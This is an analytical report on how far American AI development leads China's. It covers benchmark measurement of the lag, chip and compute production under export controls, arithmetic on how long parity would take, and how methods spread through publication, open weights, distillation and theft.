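Developers can train a model to do well on a particular public test, deliberately or by accident. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies compares this, in Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, to students who study for a standardised examination. If Chinese developers do more of it than American ones, public tests understate the American lead. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are consistent with that:

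| Test | Could developers have seen it? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | yes | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | yes | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | yes | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (software) | no | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | very unlikely | 79% | 63% | 46% |
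| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | yes | 71% | 46% | 32%, partly estimated |

The most useful comparison is between the two software tests. DeepSeek's model was five points behind Opus 4.6 on the public one and 16 behind on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. GLM-5.2 later showed the same pattern, scoring 75 per cent on the public test and 42 on PortBench. But tuning to public tests cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek's model also did badly on the hacking challenges, which are public. Strong models score so close to 100 per cent on the mathematics and science tests that these tests hide a lead even if nobody has cheated.

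Experience outside the tests gives some support to the Chinese claims. *GLM-5.3*, an article in the Interconnects newsletter, concludes that GLM-5.2 "stood up to the hype", despite an earlier suspicion that such models could not be as good as they looked. Testers can also underrate a foreign model by running it with the wrong settings, which exaggerates the American lead. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

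A change in scoring can move the estimate either way. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that in August 2026 GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to be 13 points worse than Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, adding tests on which Chinese models did somewhat worse. The gap grew from three points to 18 partly because American models improved and partly because the tests changed. Separating the two effects requires scoring the August models by the November method.

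CAISI also changed its mix of tests between April and July. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 added a hard test of hacking and dropped abstract reasoning, which had counted for a fifth of the earlier total and in which DeepSeek's model had trailed badly. This change may explain part of the fall in the lag from eight months to six. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a vendor's analysis, shows how much the mix matters. Across 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, open models stayed a little under five months behind on average, but their lag in coding shrank from 15 months to one or two, while their lag on most other measures grew moderately. China would therefore have appeared to be catching up on an index weighted towards coding and falling back on one that left coding out.

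Comparing open-weight with closed models exaggerates the American lead whenever the best Chinese model is closed, because the comparison excludes that model. It understates the lead if the best open model is American. Neither error was large in April 2026, when Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max. The exaggeration would matter more if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models. Z.ai delayed releasing the parameters of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, and dating the model from its open release would add that delay to the measured lag.

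Companies release models after finishing them, sometimes months later. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so a lag counted from the release is nearly four months shorter than one counted from the announcement. The released version may not have been identical to the one announced. Equal delays in both countries cancel out, but if American companies hold a finished model for four months and Chinese companies for one, an apparent lag of six months is really nine. A follower eager to win users may well release sooner than a leader worried about safety, in which case release dates understate the American lead.

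Companies may also keep their strongest models to themselves or share them with only a few partners. CAISI tested one such model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, alongside GLM-5.2. On the test of attacks against browser software, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, compared with 41 for GPT-5.5, the best publicly released model, and 21 for GLM-5.2. Comparing only released models would have missed almost half of the American lead on that test. But Mythos Preview was only two points ahead of GPT-5.5 on PortBench, and five points behind it on the hacking challenges. One restricted model is not much evidence, and Chinese companies may have unreleased models as well. Until outsiders can test both sides' unreleased models, the error from leaving them out could be larger than all the others.

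Most of these errors probably make the American lead look smaller than it is. That doesn't justify adding a fixed number of months to every estimate, because the errors vary in size from model to model and some overlap. For example, if a company trains its model for public tests and then releases it early, both actions shorten its apparent lag.

### How earlier estimates fared

In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) recalls that some experts put American technology three years or more ahead when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The longest lag Epoch has recorded since 2023 is 14 months. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that the United States was "only maybe three to six months ahead". His estimate was closer, but on Epoch's index DeepSeek's V3.2, released that December, only matched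 OpenAI's o3, released seven and a half months earlier in April. The public had little official evidence to check his estimate against. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. CAISI (2025) reported in November that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American models.

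Estimates of the American lead changed most dramatically after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Within days, Chow reported that the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Moonshot's own figures seemed to support him. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests the company chose, and Claude Fable 5, the strongest American model, on 12, by the blogger scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Independent evaluators placed it third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, but newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September, as ABC News' *As the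 world debates the risks of AI* (2026) noted.

These swings occur because the lag grows between Chinese releases. The standard figure measures the lag on the day a Chinese model comes out, but American models keep improving after that. Suppose a new Chinese flagship arrives every four months, always six months behind. Just before each release, the best Chinese model is 10 months behind, and the average lag is eight months. An analyst writing in the week after a release will find China catching up, and one writing three months later will find it falling back, though both countries are progressing at the same pace as before.

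### Evidence that would show a real lead

A single period of widening is weak evidence that the American lead will keep growing. In late July 2025 the best Chinese model on Epoch's index was less than two points behind the best American one. By mid-December the gap was nearly eight points, because the Chinese scores had hardly moved in five months. It was still nearly eight points the following April, after Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro had both appeared.

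To avoid that mistake, an evaluator would measure the lag each time a new Chinese model set a national record. They would use the same private tests and scoring every time, and retest the older American models the same way. The tasks would have to be hard enough that no model came near a perfect score. PortBench comes closest to this so far, but it covers only one kind of software work. Its scores for the leading Chinese models of April and June 2026, 44 and 42 per cent, are too close to show a trend.

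A lag that grew over several measurements in a row would be much harder to attribute to chance. If the lag only fluctuated at random around a constant value, three successive measurements would be in rising order one time in six, four one time in 24, and five one time in 120. The best evidence of a real and growing American lead would therefore be a lag that kept growing over four or five Chinese release cycles on tests that no developer had seen.

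## Would a lead in chips and computing power last?

Compute is the easiest part of an AI lead to count, because advanced chips come from a handful of factories, pass through customs and end up in large buildings that need cooling. For Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), analysts checked satellite images of a data centre in Inner Mongolia for turning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and parked cars to work out when each building opened. They estimated that by August 2026 the site held the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and had 170 megawatts of power for its computers.

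Computing power is usually measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their theoretical peak number of 8-bit calculations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking or software, any of which can leave much of a chip's theoretical speed unused.

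Some estimates count the chips already installed, while others count the chips made in a year. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the world's installed stock at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI. When one year's production can exceed everything installed before it, the gap in production is a better guide than today's stock to the balance three years later.

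### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) earlier found shares of about 75 and 15 per cent in a sample of large clusters. The two estimates cover different sets of chips, so they don't show that China's share has fallen.

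The Chinese figure is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese compute as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of roughly two million H100-equivalents.

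National shares also count chips by location, not by user. Chips that a Chinese company rents in a Malaysian data centre count as Malaysian. The 10 per cent figure therefore understates the compute that Chinese developers can use, and a rule that cut them off from chips rented abroad would not change the figure.

The gap in yearly production is much wider. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of its Ascend chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. But Nvidia's chips are on average nearly seven times as powerful, so Huawei's output, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's in computing power, or 6 per cent at the end of the estimate most favourable to Huawei. Broadcom, another American supplier, shipped two million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch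 AI's *AI chips*. That is more than Huawei will make in two years at its present rate.

China could not make even 880,000 by itself. Only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips use advanced memory made in China. Half use a slower kind of memory, and the remaining third depend on foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely entirely on Chinese-made advanced memory, it would produce about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output that year.

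### Where Chinese production is limited

Printing the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, a process called lithography, requires machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which export controls keep out of China. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own advanced machines before 2030. Until then, its factories must use older equipment and expose each layer several times, which is slower, costs more and goes wrong more often. A Chinese EUV machine regularly making chips for sale would show that this limit was easing. A laboratory prototype would be much weaker evidence, since a factory needs machines that run reliably for months.

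SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's processors. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should fit only about 20 per cent more than its current one. SMIC is less limited by the number of wafers it can process. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that it could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations.

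However, defects ruin many dies, and larger dies are more likely to contain one. A defect density that leaves 70 per cent of 137-square-millimetre phone processors working would leave only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. This is probably why Huawei shrank its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to 400 in the 950. TSMC had reportedly made many of the 910C dies, after Huawei bought wafers through a shell company. If analysts took apart a future Ascend chip that Huawei was selling in quantity and found large dies made by SMIC, that would be good evidence that SMIC's yields had improved.

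The tightest limit in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), layers of memory stacked beside the processor to feed it data. The United States restricted HBM exports in December 2024, in a rule described by Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Chinese firms had bought about 13 million stacks before the controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. The Chinese memory maker CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis, whose forecasts Epoch AI uses, expects it to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM would then fall from 73-fold to 11-fold.

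More memory would not bring a matching gain in compute. Over the same two years, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to rise from 2.7-fold to nine-fold. Multiplying the two advantages gives a gap in output of about 200 to one in 2026 and 100 to one in 2028, counting only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM. The 2028 gap in memory bandwidth, which matters more for some work, would be 32 to one. An analyst watching for a change should therefore check both CXMT's wafer numbers and the performance of the chips that use its memory.

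China is stronger in packaging, the assembly of processors and memory into a finished chip, because foreign companies have sent such work there for decades. Huawei wants to use this strength to get round its lithography problem by stacking one processor die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It reports that stacking raised the transistor density of a 2026 phone chip by 54 per cent. US export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools it needs.

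AI processors are much harder to stack than phone processors because they are bigger and run hotter. At the defect rate in the earlier example, about half of two-layer phone stacks would work, but only about 1 per cent of stacks made from 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced dies. If Huawei sold a stacked Ascend in volume before 2030, that would be a surprise worth taking seriously.

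Poor software can hold back even a well-made chip. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run for DeepSeek on Ascend chips. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them, up to 8,192 in one system, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack. But distant chips share connections that can become congested, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the system works.

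Chinese developers already run some popular models on domestic chips and have begun to train on them, as Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes. Training a frontier model entirely on such chips would be a much better test of whether the lead would last. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the Chinese company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic processors. Such a claim is more convincing if the developer also publishes how often the run failed and how much of the chips' theoretical speed it used. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs.

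### China's advantage in electricity

China's clearest advantage over the United States in AI inputs is electricity. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as the leader in energy, and the G7 and its partners as dominant in semiconductors. In 2025 China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity and the United States added 54, according to SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. These figures are for maximum output, which solar and wind farms reach only part of the time. SAN also cites a forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. That averages about 49 gigawatts, almost as much as all the capacity the United States added in 2025.

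China can't use its surplus electricity to make up for missing chips. The Horinger site has about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. At that rate, Huawei's output for 2026 would need less than two gigawatts, about a third of 1 per cent of the capacity China added in 2025. Plentiful electricity makes it easier to run inefficient chips, and it would matter much more if Chinese chip production grew rapidly while American companies struggled to find power. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a discussion on LessWrong, includes a comment arguing that this could happen after 2030 and let China overtake.

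### Export controls in late 2026

The United States still allows some sales. Early in 2026 it licensed Nvidia to sell China the H200, which has the same theoretical speed as the H100. By the spring Nvidia had orders but had not shipped any, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Washington required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that American policy also requires evidence that the exports will not reduce the supply to American customers. That condition is hard to meet when chip production has become a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute, as CNAS (2026) reports.

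Sales would have to reach the millions to change the balance much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s delivered in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. They would also equal one and a half times the country's stock at the end of 2025.

Smuggling shows up in trade statistics. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though mismatched customs records don't prove smuggling.

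Renting chips was simpler for Chinese companies. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not clearly cover a Chinese company that rented time on someone else's chips. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

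The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this route in November 2026. Under its new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power from advanced chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the threshold would catch any serious attempt to train one. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on the chips' use.

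Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule is not an outright ban. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS will consider each request separately. The rule may also be open to legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The effect on Chinese developers will depend on how many licences BIS grants and whether the rule survives.

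Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release date for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. The rule could push the release into 2027, according to anonymous sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. But the rule took effect only on 19 November, so it probably did not cause most of the delay so far. One source partly blamed American companies' improved safeguards against distillation.

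Moonshot is more exposed because it trains its models on rented chips, mostly abroad. A source familiar with the company told the same reporters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. This is a worst-case forecast, and Moonshot is already looking for capacity in Europe. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation would affect intermediate releases first, while losing rented compute would do more damage to the large training runs behind flagship models. If he is right, the rule's main effect should be longer gaps between flagship releases, starting to show during 2027.

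### Do the controls preserve the lead?

Supporters argue that the controls limit both the number and the quality of the chips China can make, and the evidence on HBM and lithography supports this. But the Council on Foreign Relations article exaggerates when it claims that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would still leave it below half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia is only about 25 times ahead in 2026, so a hundredfold increase from that level would put Huawei in front.

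Critics reply that the controls have created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware quotes one who says American policy has "already largely backfired". Domestic chips have gone from almost nothing before 2023 to more than 40 per cent of the Chinese market, according to SAN. Chinese AI developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips also find faults for Huawei to fix, which may improve its software faster than Huawei could alone. In 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that domestic firms had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

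Market share is weak evidence for the critics' case, because Huawei's share would rise when Nvidia left even if Huawei made no more chips. Huawei's production did nearly double between 2025 and 2026, but much of it depended on foreign memory. Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them, which they would have little reason to do if domestic chips had caught up.

Both views may be right, but about different periods. Until 2030, the controls probably deprive China of far more compute than they have led it to create. After that, China would be much harder to restrict if it had been forced to develop its own lithography, memory and software than if it had kept buying from Nvidia. American leaders who expected this would see their advantage as a window of opportunity that might close during the 2030s.

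### How long would parity take?

Suppose the leader has *R* times as much compute as the follower, and that their stocks multiply each year by *L* and *F*. If *F* is larger than *L*, the follower reaches parity after

ln *R* / ln(*F*/*L*) years.

If a follower starts with a tenth of the leader's computing power and multiplies it by 3.5 each year while the leader multiplies its own by 2.5, the ratio between them shrinks by a factor of 1.4 each year. The follower reaches parity in ln 10 / ln 1.4, or about 6.8 years.

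The best current starting point is a ratio of 7.2 to one, from the shares of 72 and 10 per cent. A reasonable figure for the leader's growth is 2.6-fold a year, the rate at which world compute capacity grew in the latest year, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the amount of new capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023.

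China's growth is harder to estimate. China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute, so its 880,000 H100-equivalents for 2026 imply a national output of about 1.1 million. Without imports, China's stock would grow to 3.1 million, a factor of 1.55. If smugglers brought in another 660,000 that year, as many as in all the years up to 2025, the factor would be about 1.9. Both factors are below 2.6, so China would fall further behind. At a factor of 1.55, a gap of 7.2 to one would become 12 to one in a year.

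| Starting gap | Leader's yearly growth | Follower's yearly growth | Years to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| 7.2 to 1 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| 7.2 to 1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 14 |
| 7.2 to 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 52 |
| 7.2 to 1 | 2.6 | 1.9 | never |
| 7.2 to 1 | 2.6 | 1.55 | never |
| 7.2 to 1 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 6.6 |
| 7.2 to 1 | 1.0 | 1.55 | 4.5 |

How long a lead lasts depends much more on the difference between the growth rates than on the starting gap. At the original rates, starting from a gap of five to one instead of 10 to one brings parity only two years closer. Cutting the follower's growth from 3.5 to 2.7 delays it by more than 45 years. Nobody knows either country's growth rate precisely enough to predict a date for parity, although the evidence for 2026 suggests that the gap is widening.

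A single policy decision could narrow the gap for a year. Importing three million H200s on top of domestic production would triple China's stock and reduce the American lead from 7.2 to one to about 6.1 to one. China would then need larger deliveries every year to keep catching up. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes a modest recovery, in which China's share of world compute rises from 11 to 15 per cent by 2031. If the American share stayed near 70 per cent, the United States would still have more than four times as much. The forecast measures compute in gigawatts, which overstates China's share because its chips do less with each unit of power.

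Without foreign memory, China's production could catch up only slowly. On Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's output is 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese high-bandwidth memory in 2026, and 100 times in 2028. The gap therefore shrinks by a factor of about 1.4 a year, as in the original example, but it starts out much larger. At that pace, Huawei would match Nvidia's yearly output in about 2041. In a more optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would still make about seven times as many, even if its output had not grown since 2028.

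The last two rows of the table show what could happen if the leader slowed down. A shortage of electricity might cut American growth to 2.0, for example. A war over Taiwan could be much worse, since TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. If the American stock stopped growing, China could reach parity in four and a half years at its present slow rate, provided its own factories kept running. The American lead in compute is less secure than the production figures suggest, because it depends on chips made in Taiwan, which China claims.

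China might also be able to match the largest American projects without matching America's total computing power. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and they divide it among many models and customers. The largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.2 million H100 chips, judging by Epoch AI's estimate that the Chinese site at Horinger is 7 per cent of its size. China's total at the end of 2025 was larger than that, but its chips were of many kinds, spread across many sites and already in use. To concentrate them on one model, the government would have to take them from other users and probably build a site many times the size of Horinger. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years to go from empty shell to full operation, so satellite images would probably reveal such a project well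 before it could train anything.

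## How quickly do new methods and capabilities reach a rival?

A follower can match a leader's result with fewer chips, because the compute needed for any given result falls every year and new methods rarely stay within one company for long. Whether an American lead would end before it mattered depends on how quickly methods and capabilities spread and how far the leader advances in the meantime.

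### The routes by which a lead leaks

The simplest way for a new method to reach a rival is publication. Every competitor can read a paper the day it appears, though they still have to build the method into their own models. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how developers have come to publish less. In 2019 OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of its GPT-2 model, but in 2023 it disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. Commercial secrecy and fear of misuse, both now common at frontier companies, slow publication.

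Open-weight release is just as fast, and nobody can reverse it. After Meta published the parameters of Llama 2 in July 2023, anyone with suitable hardware could run the model. Open release does little to reduce an American lead at present, because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but it would reduce a Chinese lead at once, because American companies could download the leading model the day it came out. Researchers at Hugging Face started trying to build a model like DeepSeek's within about a week of its release in January 2025, according to Mint's *Why ‘distillation’ has become the scariest word for AI companies*. Only the developer can slow this kind of diffusion, by delaying or withholding the parameters.

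Distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a stronger one's answers, passes on abilities without the methods that produced them. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI first released o1 in preview, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of the model's answers and turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The case appears in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Straits Times article based on Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese documents. Distillation can also greatly reduce the compute needed for training. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's abilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

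Distillation makes it cheaper to reach a level that someone else has already reached. It could therefore shorten an American lead, but it could not by itself give China one. Developers can slow distillation by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding their models' reasoning or keeping their best models off the market.

Stealing a closed model's weights would be faster still. The thief would have the whole model and need only enough chips to run it, so the lag could shrink to days. But the stolen copy would immediately start to become outdated, and the thief would not learn from it how to build the next one. There is much less evidence of such thefts than of distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese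 companies. That charge shows that insiders can be a danger, but not that anyone has stolen a frontier model.

People also carry methods from one employer to another. In 2023 Pilz and his co-authors thought that advances in efficiency were spreading mainly in this way, because companies had stopped publishing them. Moonshot's founder worked at Google and Meta, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. DeepSeek, however, prefers young recruits with no more than five years' experience, according to *DeepSeek* by Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), so few of them can have spent long at an American laboratory. It is hard to measure how quickly methods spread this way, since neither the employee nor the new employer has any reason to disclose which methods the employee brought. Visa rules, better pay and limits on what each employee can see would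 all slow the spread.

A rival may also find the method for itself. This is easier for the second company than for the first, because it knows from the first company's success that the goal is reachable and can often get hints about the method from the product. DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's o1 within months, though distillation may have helped. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also explained the developers' progress. Rediscovery needs compute as well as ideas, because many methods that work in small trials fail in large ones. A rival short of chips can run fewer large trials.

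### Why falling costs need not close the gap

Training a program to classify the images in a standard test with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues show why this fall in cost doesn't mean that followers must soon catch up with leaders.

In their model, a developer spends *i* dollars on compute. The hardware determines how many calculations that money buys, *f*ₕ(*i*), and the training method determines the performance those calculations produce, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which benefits the leader as much as anyone.

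Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score, and the leader has 10 times the follower's compute. The leader scores 50 and the follower 40. Better methods then make compute 10 times as effective for both. The follower now scores 50, as the leader recently did, but the leader scores 60. The gap is still 10 points, and it would stay at 10 however quickly the methods improved. Faster improvement would only shorten the time the follower takes to reach 50 after the leader does.

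Three changes to the example would alter the gap. If scores above 60 are useless or impossible, the follower will reach 60 too and the gap will vanish. Pilz and colleagues cite the recognition of handwritten digits, where programs passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s and had almost no room left to improve. If the leader's spending grows faster than the follower's, the gap widens. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. If the leader keeps its best methods secret, it adds to the advantage it already has from compute.

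The same gap can also matter more in some uses than in others. In algorithmic trading, a firm with a slightly faster program may take most of the profit, while a company that only needs a program to recognise a few spoken commands gains nothing from a better one. Anyone who claims that an AI lead will last should therefore name the task and explain why the follower will not soon reach the point where further improvement stops mattering.

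Some new methods favour whoever has more compute. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer needed about a sixth as much compute in very small training runs, but only a twenty-sixth as much in runs 30 times as large. If the saving grows steadily with scale, a developer with a tenth of the compute gets an efficiency gain about 2.6 times smaller from the same method. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, which summarises the research, attributes most of the past decade's gains in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, to methods of this kind. The experiments were tiny by modern standards, and the researchers extrapolated from them by a factor of about 100,000. If the result holds for frontier models, even methods the leader published in full would help the follower less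 than the leader.

### How fast does the cost of a given result fall?

Estimates of how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year range from threefold to about 60-fold. The lowest comes from a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho, which covered 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on one scale and estimates a sixfold fall. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a 16-fold or about 60-fold fall, depending on how he averages his results.

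If the leader has *R* times the follower's compute, and the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of *g* each year, the follower matches the result after

ln *R* / ln *g* years.

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, *R* is 10:

| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time to match the result |
|---|---|---|
| Paper led by Ho, 2024 | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months |
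| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Scher, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Scher, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

The calculation holds the follower's compute constant and assumes that the follower has the leader's methods from the start. If secrecy kept those methods from the follower for six months, the follower would match the result six months later than calculated. If the follower's compute grew, the follower would match the result sooner.

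Cheaper hardware also helps a follower that is short of money. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.3-fold. Combined with the threefold figure, that cuts the wait for a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget from 25 months to 20. Chinese developers can't count on all of this gain because export controls keep the newest chips from them.

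A lead in chips gains less time when new methods spread faster. If the American advantage in compute grew from 7.2 to one to 12 to one, as it could in a year if China imported no chips, the wait would rise from 13 months to 17 at a sixfold annual rate, but only from about six months to seven at a sixtyfold rate.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pre-training, but much recent progress came from later stages, especially from training models to reason at length before they answer. Distillation also explains some of the difference. Researchers usually count the compute used to train the student but not the teacher, which makes a distilled model look remarkably efficient. Ho and colleagues leave known distilled models out of their main estimate to isolate the effect of better methods. Scher includes them because a real follower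 will use whatever help it can get.

Scher's approach is the simplest. For each of a dozen levels on the Artificial Analysis index, he recorded the least compute any developer had yet used to reach that level, and measured how fast the record fell. The results vary widely. At one level, xAI got there first with a very large training run, and Anthropic matched it about a week later with far less compute. The compute needed therefore appeared to fall 30,000-fold a year, although methods had not improved that much in a week.

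A critic who replied to the post suspected that two wasteful models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had produced the high figures. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, and the critic withdrew the objection. The critic still thought the estimate somewhat high, partly because developers tune later models more closely to the tests, but agreed that threefold was too low for a follower catching up. Their forecasts for the following year were close, with the critic predicting a 13-fold fall and Scher a 20-fold fall.

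One pair of models supports the higher figures. Alibaba trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with about a tenth of the compute it had used for Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and the newer model did better on tests. Both came from one company, so secrecy caused no delay. But the newer model writes much longer answers, which shifts some of the computing from training to use. That matters to a country short of chips, which must do the extra computing every time someone uses the model.

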